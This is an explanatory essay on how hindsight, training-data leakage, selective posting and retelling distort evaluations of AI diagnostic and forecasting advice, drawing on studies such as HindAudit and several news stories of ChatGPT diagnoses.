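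They also tested their methods on a case where they knew the truth. They trained two copies of one model on the same text, except that one copy's text included news-style documents stating the outcomes of forecasting questions. The jump at the cutoff correctly showed which copy had seen the outcomes, but at 0.052 it was about twice the true average gain of 0.024. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so that copy learned to lean towards "no", which hurt its forecasts after the cutoff and made the jump larger.

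### How much a partial leak is worth

A model doesn't need to remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie assume that leakage pulls a forecast part of the way from its honest value towards the result. They call the fraction w, where 0 means no pull and 1 means that the model simply gives the answer. The remaining error is then (1 − w) times the honest error. Since the Brier score squares the error, the gain from leakage is:

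gain = honest squared error × w(2 − w)

Suppose an honest forecast gives a 30% chance to something that then happens. The error is 0.7, and its square is 0.49.

| w | Forecast | Squared error | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.2401 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.1225 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

When w is 0.5, the forecast moves halfway to the truth, but the model gets three quarters of the possible gain. A forecast of 65% also doesn't look like a remembered answer, so a reader could easily mistake it for good judgment.

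The formula also shows that leakage helps most when the result was a surprise. If the forecast without leakage had been 90%, the squared error would have been only 0.01, so even perfect knowledge of the outcome could not have improved the score by more than that.

The experiment with two copies broadly supported this. At the highest dose, 64 documents per question, the copy with the answers gained 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted a larger gain on the hardest questions because it assumes the model absorbs the answers equally well on every question. It also assumes that leaked information always points towards the correct answer, which may not be true of early or mistaken reports.

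### Which tests work for private advice

Most of what these researchers found about training data matters little in the woman's case, because even her August post would probably not change a later model much. In the two-copy experiment, one document stating an outcome improved the Brier score by only about 0.01 on average, and that document was about the exact question the researchers asked. A newer model could still have been trained on medical guidance published after March, which would be leakage even though the guidance isn't about her.

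Comparing scores before and after a training cutoff would not help her either. The comparison requires many questions with known outcomes, and she has only one. More importantly, the cutoff is unrelated to when her diagnosis entered the assistant's memory.

Jia's four versions are easier to adapt. She could paste different sets of notes into a chat with memory and search switched off, and ask the March question with each set.

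| Notes in the chat | What the answers would show |
|---|---|
| Everything stored by July | How the assistant answers when it has the result |
| The July notes without the diagnosis | Whether clues such as her thyroid medicine are enough |
| Only what it had stored by March | How it answers without later information |
| The March notes plus a false note that a blood test found anaemia | Whether it puts first whatever the notes say |

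Answers vary from one run to the next, so she should ask perhaps 20 times under each condition. If the model listed a thyroid problem first in 19 of 20 answers with the July notes and 3 of 20 with the March notes, the later notes would explain most of its apparent skill. Including the false note shows whether the model recognises a thyroid problem or just repeats a recorded diagnosis.

She can use the same model as a control by removing the later notes, provided the company still offers that model and she knows what the assistant had stored in March. The forecasting researchers don't have this option. They have to find a different model because they can't remove an outcome from a finished model's training.

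She could use the formula if she asked the assistant for probabilities. Suppose it gave the thyroid a 10% chance with the March notes and 82% with the July notes. The later notes would have moved the forecast 80% of the way to the truth, so w is 0.8, and the July answer would get 96% of the possible gain. With only a ranked list, she could count how often the thyroid came first but could not calculate w.

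Checking claims one by one also works for private advice, and it needs no special software. If the July answer mentions her diagnosis, medicine or specialist, she knows later information reached the model. She can't rule this out just because the answer mentions none of them.

The man with the mortgage has a harder problem because his outcome was public. Clearing the assistant's notes would not remove what a newer model learned about interest rates in training, and telling the model to forget it would only partly work. He would need a model whose training ended well before March, with no access to live search. A bank with thousands of saved mortgage conversations could look for a jump at the model's training cutoff, but if they all concerned the same rise in rates, they would provide little more evidence than his single case.

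## How a case written up later gives away its answer

If the woman rewrites her question after the June blood test, her new wording can help the assistant reach the right answer even if she doesn't mention her thyroid. People who know what was wrong also know which of their symptoms mattered, and they tend to describe those. Emptying the assistant's memory, switching off its search and using a model trained before March don't prevent this.

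### The question in March and in July

Suppose the woman no longer had her March message in July and wrote the question again from memory.

| When she wrote it | What she typed |
|---|---|
| March | "I've been tired for two months. What's wrong with me?" |
| July | "For months I've been exhausted and freezing cold, even indoors. I've put on weight without eating any more than usual, and my skin is really dry. What could it be?" |

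The July message gives away the answer without naming a disease, even though everything in it could be true. In March she had no reason to connect feeling cold with being tired, but in July she mentions feeling cold in her first sentence. She also says she gained weight "without eating any more than usual", which rules out the most ordinary explanation. Before her diagnosis, she might not have thought to rule it out. She leaves out that she was sleeping badly and feeling low, which would have pointed towards depression, because neither seems important any more.

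Some invented numbers show how much this selection can matter. Suppose 2% of tired patients have an underactive thyroid, and that feeling cold, gaining weight and having dry skin are each three times as common in those patients as in other tired people. If the three symptoms are independent, together they multiply the odds by 27 and raise the probability from 2% to 36%. Suppose also that bad sleep and low mood are each a third as common in the thyroid patients. All five facts together would give a probability of about 6%. If she left out the last two, the model could weigh the other three correctly and still give an estimate about six times too high.

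The July message also makes the dates unclear. If she started gaining weight in May, the assistant could not have learned of it by asking in March, yet "for months" makes it sound like part of the original problem. In *Observed, Curated, Reused* (2026), Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger measured a similar loss in hospital records. When they kept only a quarter of patients' hospital visits, both diagnoses in a pair still appeared 79.4% of the time, but the share of pairs in which the records showed which diagnosis came first fell from 76.8% to 12.9%. An account built from a few remembered episodes may likewise preserve what happened much better than when it happened.

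The rewriting can make the assistant look better or worse, depending on how people use it. If the woman sends the July message to the assistant, it will probably put the thyroid first and look better than it did in March. If she shows a friend the July message next to the March answer, the friend will wonder how any competent adviser could have put the thyroid fourth.

### Emergency cases described in four ways

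Many published tests of medical AI rely on cases written up after the diagnosis. Test makers can't go back and examine the patients, so they work from hospital records, most often the discharge summary that a doctor writes when the patient leaves. Zhu and colleagues built an audit called HindAudit to measure how much easier cases become when they are written up afterward.

One study used MIMIC-IV, a database of records from an American hospital, to compare four descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients. Four language models read one description at a time and chose the main diagnosis from 50 groups of conditions.

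| What the model read | Correct diagnoses, average of four models |
|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2% |
| Information recorded on arrival | 25.4% |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% |

The arrival version contained the complaint, vital signs, pain score and urgency that staff recorded when the patient came in, along with allergies, earlier illnesses and family history. A language model wrote the benchmark-style summaries from the later records, following the published instructions of an existing test. Under those instructions, a summary must describe the patient's situation before hospital and is rejected if it states the diagnosis.

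The four models were Microsoft's Phi-4 and three sizes of Qwen2.5, all small by current standards. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 8B, had the lowest scores and the largest gaps. Stronger models would probably score higher on every version, but their gaps might be larger or smaller.

Zhu and colleagues found these gaps while exploring their data, after several planned tests of other ideas had failed. They therefore tested for the gaps again in 1,091 other patients, having first written down that a replication would require both to be statistically significant and at least five percentage points. The summaries beat the arrival information by 11.1 points and the discharge histories beat it by 18.1, so both gaps replicated. But these patients came from the same hospital database, so another hospital's records could give different figures.

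The size of the gap also depended on the instructions to the model. When the researchers reworded the task for one of the Qwen models, the summaries' advantage fell from 14.9 points to 10.0, and the discharge histories' advantage fell from 20.7 to 7.1. The style of the text mattered less, as rewriting the arrival information as a narrative raised accuracy by only 1.5 points.

An earlier planned test of the summaries had failed because of how the researchers measured success. They had trained simple text classifiers to predict a diagnosis from the words in a description. The classifiers were right 35.7% of the time with the main complaint and 49.1% with the summary. But the researchers had chosen in advance to measure the average probability given to the right diagnosis, which barely changed because the classifier for the summaries was right more often but less confident. They reported the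 test as failed, as their rules required.

### Why hiding the diagnosis doesn't help much

Test makers usually try to prevent giveaways by removing cases that name the diagnosis. In HindAudit, this filter rejected 34.6% of the summaries, and 46.9% of those that passed still contained a word associated with the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues then deleted such words from all four versions. The models' accuracy fell by three to five points on each version, but the gaps stayed about the same, at 14.8 points for the summaries and 20.3 for the discharge histories.

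The remaining clues were mostly descriptions of symptoms. "Melena", the medical word for black, tarry stools, was a strong clue to bleeding in the gut, and "flatus" to a blocked intestine. No single kind of word explained the advantage. The researchers tried separately deleting words about diagnoses, tests, treatments, the hospital stay and the patient's history, and each deletion changed the text classifier's accuracy by less than one point. With all five groups deleted, the classifier was still 14 points more accurate than with the main complaint alone. The woman's July message didn't contain the word "thyroid", so deleting that word would not change it.

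Replacing a word with a blank can make the answer easier to guess than deleting the word. When Zhu and colleagues replaced diagnosis words with a placeholder instead of deleting them, the classifier's accuracy on the summaries rose from 49.1% to 52.5%. The blanks probably showed how often and where the original text had named the diagnosis, which differs between conditions.

Benchmark makers have also worried that simulated test results could give away the diagnosis. Some benchmarks let an AI order examinations, and if the patient never had the one it orders, another program, which has often been given the diagnosis, makes up the result. Zhu and colleagues checked whether a classifier trained on real laboratory results could identify the diagnosis more easily from the made-up ones. Giving the program the diagnosis raised the classifier's accuracy by at most 1.4 points. The check covered only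 laboratory tests, though, and a made-up scan report would have more room for hints.

### What the gap includes

The 14-point advantage of the summaries is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. Zhu and colleagues give the example of an invented patient, a 68-year-old woman who arrives feeling weak, with a fast pulse and low blood pressure. The later summary adds that she has had black, tarry stools for two days and takes ibuprofen daily for her knee. Those details point to bleeding in the gut. A doctor who knew the answer may have picked them out afterwards, but the patient may equally have told the first nurse who asked. MIMIC-IV doesn't include the notes that emergency doctors wrote on arrival, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of hindsight from that of information already available on arrival.

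The same uncertainty applies to the woman's July message. If she was already cold in March and a good adviser would have asked about it, the July message shows what the assistant missed by not asking. Her weight gain doesn't show this, because it didn't happen until May.

The gap also varied widely between conditions. The summaries raised accuracy by 48 points for blocked intestines and 34 for strokes caused by a blocked artery, both of which doctors usually confirm with a scan or a procedure. They did not help with headache, nausea or unexplained chest pain, where the complaint is practically the diagnosis. These figures are rough, since each comes from between 10 and 31 patients. An underactive thyroid seems closer to the first group, because its early symptoms are vague and doctors confirm it with a blood test.

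The gap narrowed but remained when the AI could gather more evidence. Six models read a description, ordered up to eight examinations and received the patients' real results. They averaged 30.7% with the arrival information, 37.9% with the summaries and 43.2% with the discharge histories. Their ranking hardly changed, with only two models swapping places between the arrival information and the summaries. A test built from later records may still identify the better of two models, at least when they differ as much as these did. But it poorly predicts how often either would be right about a patient who has just arrived, and someone judging a single answer has no ranking to use.

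### Rare diseases

Treatments can reveal a diagnosis too. A 2026 audit by Jian Yang and others, cited by Zhu and colleagues, showed that language models infer rare diseases from treatments mentioned in the case description. For example, a child who receives an infusion of a missing enzyme every two weeks almost certainly has one of a small number of inherited disorders, and doctors would not have started the infusions without a diagnosis. In HindAudit, deleting treatment words made little difference for common emergencies, possibly because treatments such as fluids and antibiotics fit many conditions.

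A published case report can also give away its answer by becoming part of the reference material. Ahmed and colleagues studied programs that diagnose rare diseases by comparing a patient's symptoms with a public catalogue, the Human Phenotype Ontology. It lists each disease's symptoms and cites a source for each one, often a case report. Test makers also turn case reports into test patients. Once the catalogue's editors have processed a report, the program may be comparing a test patient's symptoms with a list partly copied from that patient's own case report.

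The researchers followed 991 such patients through successive versions of the catalogue. They scored each answer by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right disease comes first, 1/2 if second and 1/4 if fourth. With their main program, the average score was 0.26 just before the catalogue first cited a patient's report and 0.84 in the version that cited it. The score fell to 0.05 when they stripped that later version of everything that cited the report.

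It fell below 0.26 partly because other diseases had gained entries in the meantime, and partly because the researchers removed symptoms that other publications supported. When they looked only at symptoms that no other publication supported, the report still accounted for a gain of 0.37. Scores rose by only 0.002 for patients whose reports the catalogue had not newly cited, so the catalogue's general growth did not cause the gain.

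These programs are much simpler than an AI assistant, but testing an assistant on published cases raises a similar problem. Restoring a patient's original words would not be enough if the assistant could look up the answer in the published report.

### Choosing the facts after seeing them all

The woman chose her July facts after learning the answer. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, had a language model do something similar. The main experiment used 181 medical cases that the model could diagnose correctly from the full description. In one condition, the model saw only the opening complaint and had to request further facts one at a time. In the other, it read the completed case, without the official diagnosis, and picked the most useful facts in order. A fresh run of the model then diagnosed the case from the opening complaint and the facts gathered or picked so far.

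| Requests made or facts picked | Correct when the model had to ask | Correct when it picked from the full case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8% | 55.8% |
| 3 | 33.1% | 73.5% |
| 6 | 42.0% | 75.7% |
| 12 | 52.5% | 77.3% |

One well-chosen fact helped the model more than twelve requests did. Some requests produced nothing new because the model asked for something it already had or something the case didn't contain, so three requests produced an average of only 2.09 new facts. But when Ling cut the chosen facts to the same number, they still led to the right diagnosis in 63.0% of cases. In the 120 cases where Ling tried a menu of things to ask about, with the results hidden, accuracy after three requests was 31.7% with or without the menu.

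In 64.6% of cases, the model made six requests without getting the fact it had ranked most important when it could see everything. In a thyroid case, that fact could be "I'm always cold." Ling then took cases the model had misdiagnosed and added either the missing fact or a comparable one from the same case. In the 33 cases that allowed the fullest comparison, the top-ranked fact corrected the diagnosis 38.8 percentage points more often than the comparable one.

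The order of the facts also mattered. Averaged over the first six steps, accuracy was 70.3% with the picked facts in their chosen order and 44.3% with the order reversed. But the model made a new diagnosis after each fact, so much of this difference comes from the best clues arriving late when the order is reversed. The woman's July message gives all its facts at once, so moving the cold to the end might change the answer very little.

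Ling's model had probably worked out the answer by the time it chose the facts, because it could solve all of these cases even without the official diagnosis. It is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a person who writes up a case knowing how it ended. No adviser could match its choices in advance, because whether a question is worth asking depends partly on the reply. An assistant that has to ask for the facts may do worse than Ling's model even if its questions are good.

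A complete case also allows an easier kind of question. According to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), Arya Rao and colleagues tested how models including GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4 reason at different stages of a case. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But every model failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions a doctor should consider early on. A whole list is harder to get right than a single name, so missing information doesn't explain the whole difference. The March answer was such a list, and checking whether its first item matched the blood test treats it as a final diagnosis.

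### When people describe a case without knowing the answer

In the study by Bean and colleagues, members of the public described a case to an AI without knowing what was wrong. They named a relevant condition far less often than the same models did when given the full scenario. The difference could reflect the advantage of a case written by someone who knows the answer, but it may also have other causes.

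The scenarios did resemble a case written up later, in that three doctors drafted and revised them until they all agreed on the best course of action, which ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then read the finished texts and listed the relevant conditions. Real messages to an assistant don't go through this kind of revision. Even so, the models chose the right course of action from the full scenarios only 56.3% of the time, so a text can make the condition easy to name without making it clear what to do.

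But the participants had those scenarios in front of them, and many still left out details that would have helped, presumably because they couldn't tell which ones mattered. Of the 16 people whose first messages the researchers found incomplete, only 7 mentioned more symptoms later. Some narrowed the conversation with questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" One seems to have deliberately held back information to test the model's suggestions. Someone who already knew the diagnosis would probably have made fewer of these omissions, and the study gives some idea of how damaging they can be.

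Much of the difference arose after the participants described the case. The models mentioned a relevant condition in conversation about twice as often as participants included one in their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were relevant, and participants had trouble picking out the right ones. People in a comparison group, who could use a web search or anything else they would normally use at home, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. Hindsight played no part in these results, because no participant learned an outcome and nobody rewrote a case afterwards.

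In a direct test, patients would describe their symptoms before a diagnosis and again afterwards, and both descriptions would go to the same model. None of the studies described here did this. HindAudit comes closest, but hospital staff wrote its arrival records and doctors wrote the later ones, so the records differ in author as well as date. If the woman finds her March message, she can make the comparison for her own case by giving each version to the same model several times, with memory and search off. Any consistent difference between the two sets of answers would come from what she changed in the question.

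## Which stories get told and how they change in the telling

Strangers who read the woman's August post see neither her March conversation nor the experiences of people who never posted. People decide whether to tell a story and which details to keep. Together, these choices can make an assistant look much better or worse than it is, even if everyone is honest.

### How half the posts can show success at 2% accuracy

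Suppose a million people ask an assistant about symptoms their doctors haven't explained, and it gives the right answer to 2% of them. That makes 20,000 successes and 980,000 failures. Successes make better stories than failures, in which the assistant usually suggests something and a test rules it out. Suppose, then, that one person in 100 posts about a success, but only one in 5,000 posts about a failure. Readers see 200 success stories and 196 failures, and might conclude that the assistant is right about half the time.

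Among all users, there are 2 successes for every 98 failures. People are 50 times as likely to post a success as a failure, so by Bayes's rule there are 100 successes for every 98 failures among the posts. The table keeps the same posting rates and changes only the accuracy.

| True accuracy | Success posts | Failure posts | Share of posts showing success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 196 | 51% |
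| 10% | 1,000 | 180 | 85% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 98% |
| 80% | 8,000 | 40 | 99.5% |

Someone reading these posts could hardly tell an assistant that is right half the time from one that is right 80% of the time, because the number of success posts rises with the number of people asking as well as with accuracy.

OpenAI says that hundreds of millions of people consult ChatGPT about wellness every week, according to Michigan Public's *ChatGPT saved my life* (2026), an NPR report. If 200 million people asked and ChatGPT solved a medical mystery for one in a million of them, there would be 200 new cases a week to post about. The report notes that stories of lifesaving advice are appearing more often, which could mean better advice or simply more users.

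### Who speaks up

The ratio of 50 is invented, but other health products provide real evidence. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (de Barra, Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) compared Amazon reviews of the Atkins diet book with a clinical trial that gave participants the same book. After about six months on the diet, 93% of reviewers reported losing at least 10 kg, compared with 27% of trial participants. If the whole gap comes from who chose to write, people who lost that much were about 35 times as likely to post their results as people who didn't. This estimate is rough because only five of the 69 reviewers reported losing less, and some reviewers may have exaggerated. Fake reviews are an unlikely explanation, since the gap was similar throughout 16 years of reviews.

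The gap was smaller for herbal and vitamin fertility pills. About 53% of reviewers who had taken them for around a month reported a pregnancy, while 38% of women in a study of natural conception became pregnant in their first cycle. The odds ratio was only 1.8, but the true ratio was probably higher because the reviewers included more people with fertility problems. Conventional products show the same pattern. In *Reporting Bias Inflates the Reputation of Medical Treatments*, De Barra found that online reviewers of one cholesterol product reported an average drop of 45 mg/dl, compared with 14 mg/dl in trials.

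De Barra and colleagues showed mathematically that selective reporting can also make the worse of two products look better. Suppose assistants A and B each handle 100 cases. A solves 10, partly helps in 60 and fails in 30, while B solves 10 and fails in 90. If everyone with a solved case posts about it, half of those who got partial help do, and nobody else does, A gets 40 posts, of which 10 describe a solved case. B gets 10 posts, all describing a solved case, so it looks like the better assistant.

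### What retelling does to memory

Once people decide to tell a story, they rarely try to reproduce everything. In laboratory tests of recall, people usually aim for accuracy and detail, but Marsh (2007), in *Retelling is not the same as recalling*, points out that conversational retelling depends on the speaker's goals and audience. In *Spinning the stories of our lives*, participants recorded how they told others about events in their lives. They labelled 61% of their retellings as distorted, meaning they had exaggerated, played down, added or left out something, but only 42% as inaccurate. Evidently, people don't always think that leaving something out makes a story inaccurate. The woman might likewise consider "The AI spotted it" accurate.

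Telling a story for a purpose can also change the teller's memory. Tversky and Marsh (2000), in *Biased Retellings of Events Yield Biased Memories*, had 62 students read a murder mystery with two suspects and an equal number of clues against each. Some students wrote a speech urging a jury to convict one suspect, while others wrote down what they remembered about one. Twenty minutes later, everyone tried to recall the original story. Students who had argued for a conviction remembered more of the evidence against their suspect than against the other one, and their mistakes tended to incriminate that suspect. The other students had written down about as many incriminating facts but didn't show this bias, so repeating the facts doesn't fully explain it. Arguing a case seems to give people a framework that later guides what they remember.

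The effect was weaker when students wrote about a fictional roommate, either recommending them to a fraternity or sorority or complaining about them to the housing office. Several differences narrowly missed statistical significance. Complaints biased memory more than recommendations did, so someone who posts about bad AI advice might distort their own memory more than someone who posts praise. These experiments used made-up stories and short delays, but *How Storytelling Shapes Memory and Impressions of Relationship Events* found that telling the story of a real conflict with a partner still biased people's impressions of it eight weeks later.

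In her August post, the woman argues in the assistant's favor, much as the students argued against a suspect in their speeches. By autumn she may sincerely remember the assistant's answer as mostly about her thyroid.

Advice that lists many possibilities is especially easy to misremember in this way, because one item on the list often turns out to be right. Suppose an assistant always lists six possible causes, with chances of 30%, 20%, 10%, 5%, 5% and 5% of being right. Its first suggestion is right 30% of the time, but the list includes the right cause 75% of the time. Users who remember only the item that proved right will say "it told me what I had" in 75% of cases, which makes the assistant seem more than twice as accurate as its first suggestions were.

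### Passing the story on

More details disappear when other people repeat the story. The American Marketing Association's *Playing the Broken Phone Game* (2022) describes research by Shiri Melumad, Robert Meyer and Yoon Duk Kim in which news lost facts, gained opinions and became more negative as people retold it one after another. The researchers analysed data from 11,000 participants, according to Penn Today's *How information gets distorted*.

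A careful summary along the way can limit how much a story is distorted in retelling. In *Message distortion in information cascades*, online workers repeatedly shortened summaries of medical research. Errors built up from one version to the next, but when the intermediate summaries were good, the final versions were less distorted than summaries of the same length that workers wrote directly from the original.

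Even if stories become more negative as people retell them, an assistant's reputation may not suffer, because stories about AI advice often include someone else to criticise, such as doctors who missed a diagnosis.

### The boy with a tethered spinal cord

In September 2023, TODAY's *A boy saw 17 doctors over 3 years for chronic pain* told the story of Alex, whose pain began when he was four. His mother, Courtney, entered his symptoms and MRI notes into ChatGPT "line by line", and mentioned that he wouldn't sit cross-legged. ChatGPT suggested tethered cord syndrome, in which tissue attaches to the spinal cord and stretches it. Courtney took the idea to a new neurosurgeon, who looked at Alex's MRI images and pointed out where the cord was attached. Alex then had surgery to release it.

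This is good evidence that the diagnosis was right. TODAY also interviewed the neurosurgeon who treated Alex, so the account doesn't rest on his mother's word alone. The article gives much less evidence about ChatGPT's performance, because it doesn't include a transcript, ChatGPT's other suggestions or the number of attempts. Courtney spent a night at the computer and "eventually found" the syndrome, so it could have come up in the first answer or the twentieth. Alex was still recovering from the operation, so TODAY couldn't report whether his pain had gone.

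ChatGPT and the 17 doctors also had different tasks. The family's dentist saw a small boy who was chewing things, while ChatGPT received three years of symptoms and the MRI notes. The article doesn't say how many of the doctors had seen the scan. The neurosurgeon who recognised the problem had an advantage too, because Courtney had told her what to look for.

Other outlets made ChatGPT look more impressive and the doctors look worse. Radiology Business' *After seeing 17 different doctors, boy with rare condition receives diagnosis* reported that Courtney got "immediate answers". In The Decoder's *ChatGPT accurately diagnoses child's chronic pain after 17 doctors fail*, ChatGPT "spit out" the diagnosis. That headline also says the doctors failed, while TODAY's says only that the boy saw them.

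### The gene variant

In July 2025, news sites picked up a Reddit post by someone with more than ten years of unexplained symptoms. The Daily Dot's *My doctor was super shocked* quotes the post, which the poster later deleted. Testing through the service Function Health showed that the poster had two copies of A1298C, a variant of the MTHFR gene, which helps the body process folate. ChatGPT concluded that the poster's symptoms and lab results fitted the variant, and that the poster's body might not be using vitamin B12 properly. The poster's doctor reportedly agreed that it all added up, and the symptoms "largely resolved" after B12 supplements.

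The Daily Dot points out that a genetic test found the mutation, and that ChatGPT probably linked it to the symptoms afterwards. Other versions credited ChatGPT with the discovery. The Decoder's *ChatGPT helped identify a genetic MTHFR mutation* says the cause was a mystery until ChatGPT pointed to the mutation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, shared the post, according to PYMNTS's *Reddit Post Reignites Debate Over AI's Role in Medical Advice*, which says ChatGPT identified a "rare" mutation that a physician later confirmed. But according to The Decoder, the poster had said that 7% to 12% of people have the mutation.

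Medical bodies doubt that the variant explains such symptoms. Hickey, Curry and Toriello (2013), in *ACMG Practice Guideline*, written for the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, list two copies of this variant among the results that seem unlikely to matter clinically, and warn that patients' medical problems are often wrongly blamed on MTHFR. The CDC, the US public health agency, says in its later *MTHFR Gene Variant and Folic Acid Facts* that there isn't enough evidence that A1298C alone significantly affects how the body processes folate. The RACGP, the Australian family doctors' college, says in *MTHFR gene testing* (2022) that variations in the gene have no causal link to particular diseases, and advises doctors to avoid the test.

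The test may have confirmed the variant, but nothing in these accounts confirms that the variant caused the symptoms. The improvement is weak evidence, because the symptoms might have faded anyway or the supplements might have helped for another reason. *Post Hoc Bias in Treatment Decisions*, a survey using medical scenarios, found that people strongly favour continuing a treatment if they improve after starting it, even though something else may have caused the improvement. The doctor's agreement shows only that the explanation sounded plausible. If the medical bodies are right, the explanation was poor even though the symptoms improved. As in the first story, there is no transcript, full list of suggestions or record of how many attempts were made.

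### A testimonial from the company

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published the third story. *When answers ran out, she asked ChatGPT* (2026) is about Lauren Bannon, whose little fingers stopped bending properly in early 2024. A specialist diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis, and months later she developed severe stomach pain. She entered her symptoms and blood results into ChatGPT and asked what mimics rheumatoid arthritis. It pointed her towards Hashimoto's disease, in which the immune system attacks the thyroid, and suggested a thyroid antibody test. Her doctor resisted because her other thyroid results were normal, but she insisted.

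The antibody level was about six times normal. A neck scan then showed two lumps, and a biopsy found they were cancerous. Bannon had her thyroid removed and believes that ChatGPT saved her life.

The biopsy confirmed the cancer, but ChatGPT had suggested Hashimoto's disease. The antibody result supports that suggestion, and OpenAI says the cancer was "probably related". ChatGPT deserves some credit for a useful next step, but the account doesn't show that it suspected cancer. The account also doesn't establish what caused the problems with Bannon's fingers and stomach, or whether treatment cured them. She also says the cancer would have spread without ChatGPT, but nobody can check that.

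The natural answer to a question about what mimics arthritis is a list of diseases, but the account names only one. It includes no transcript and no count of the other ideas Bannon pursued during those late-night conversations. A company has an obvious reason to choose a success for its website, so this story was selected a second time after Bannon decided to tell it.

### What a success story can prove

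One well-documented case is enough to show that something is possible, which is worth knowing even without a success rate. Alex's case shows that a parent could get a correct and uncommon diagnosis from ChatGPT in 2023.

A low success rate can also be acceptable if suggestions are easy to check. Asking a neurosurgeon to look again at an existing scan takes little effort compared with enduring years of pain, so a family might reasonably follow up a suggestion with a 2% chance of being right. But the success posts leave out any harm from the other 98% of suggestions. RACGP lists anxiety, unnecessary investigations and wasted money among the possible harms of MTHFR testing in healthy people, and a wrong suggestion from an assistant could have similar effects.

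### Stories of harm are selected too

Harmful advice also makes a good story. Michigan Public mentions a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting down on salt, then took sodium bromide and developed paranoia and hallucinations. Robert Wachter, head of the medical department at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a patient with treatable testicular cancer whom an AI had advised to try ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug. Michigan Public also mentions lawsuits accusing OpenAI of causing psychological harm. Doctors and lawyers hear about people who came to harm after using AI, but people who received sensible advice have no reason to contact them about it.

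These stories can have the same gaps as the success stories. The report doesn't quote what ChatGPT told the man about salt, so readers can't tell whether it recommended sodium bromide, mentioned it in another context or left out a warning.

Stories of harm could also mislead readers if the posting rates in the earlier calculation were reversed. Suppose an assistant gives good advice to 98% of a million people, but one in 100 failures becomes a public story and only one in 5,000 successes does. Readers would see 200 failures and 196 successes. This may be closer to what happens with routine questions, where good advice is unremarkable and a serious mistake is news. In long-unsolved cases, people expect failure, so a success is surprising. Selection could therefore make the same assistant seem better than it is at solving medical mysteries and more dangerous than it is for everyday questions.

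Some failures never become stories. A user who follows bad advice may never find out that it was bad, and someone who dies can't report what happened. De Barra and colleagues suggest that doctors' memories can mislead them in a similar way. Doctors stop seeing the patients who die, and the ones they still see are healthier, so a harmful treatment such as bloodletting can seem to work.

Readers add a further bias when they choose what to share. Earlier research summarised in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* found that people tend to pass on information that fits their first impression of a risk and neglect information that doesn't. Enthusiasts and sceptics may therefore see quite different sets of true stories about the same assistant.

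Researchers could measure whether all this favours AI assistants overall. They could recruit people when they first ask for advice, save the full conversations, record how every case turns out, and see which cases become public stories and how those stories differ from the conversations. De Barra and colleagues were able to estimate the bias in diet reviews because a clinical trial had followed people whether or not they lost weight. None of the studies described here has made that comparison for AI advice.

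## When language models review past advice or learn from it

A company that wants to check thousands of old conversations can't ask a doctor to read them all, so it may have a language model grade them. If the model reads about the woman's blood test before it grades the March answer, it has the same information about the outcome as a human reviewer would, even though it has no stake in the case. Some AI agents also write lessons from their own results and read them before the next task, so one misjudged result can affect later decisions.

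### Models as reviewers

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades another system's output. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found 134 healthcare studies that used one. Where studies compared the judges with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied a lot between tasks. They warn that judges may favour the first of two answers, longer answers, or answers from related models. Testers can counter these biases by shuffling the order, controlling the length and hiding which model wrote each answer.

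None of these precautions hides the outcome. Agreement with experts doesn't rule out outcome bias, because the experts may have it too. The supervisors in Rotterdam graded the same reasoning about a point lower after a bad outcome, and a model that copied them perfectly would reproduce that gap.

### Whether models show hindsight bias

*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) tested language models with a study of how hindsight affects judgments of legal responsibility. The models showed much larger hindsight effects than people had, according to Nakayashiki (2026) in *Lessons from Luck*. Those models date from early 2024 or before, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

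Nakayashiki also cites *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning* (2026), in which Matsuura and colleagues found that models' judgments shifted when the models had a patient's complete timeline. The shift is a bias only if the model was supposed to judge what people could have known earlier. If the question is what was wrong with the patient, later test results are proper evidence.

A test must therefore compare the model's answer with what it would have said without knowing the outcome. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), a collection of such tests, counts a model as showing hindsight bias when its answer moves towards the true value after it has seen that value.

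Jhang (2026) made this comparison in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, using 90 short descriptions of situations, each with two possible outcomes. In one session, a model estimated how likely an outcome was. In another, it read that the outcome had happened, with instructions to set this aside and predict from the situation alone. A model with hindsight bias would give a higher estimate after reading the outcome.

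The estimates were lower the second time in all four set-ups that Jhang tested formally: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two settings. After statistical adjustment, the drop was at least 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the set-up. These drops are small, and they are weaker evidence than a planned result because Jhang had planned to test only for a rise.

The models may have been overcorrecting. When Jhang left out the instruction to set the outcome aside, Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates were 3.9 points higher. But the models may also have seen these public test questions in training, and the study doesn't establish the cause. A judge that overcorrects would still be unfair, because it might decide that a thyroid problem had been less likely in March than it was, and be too generous to an answer that ranked it fourth.

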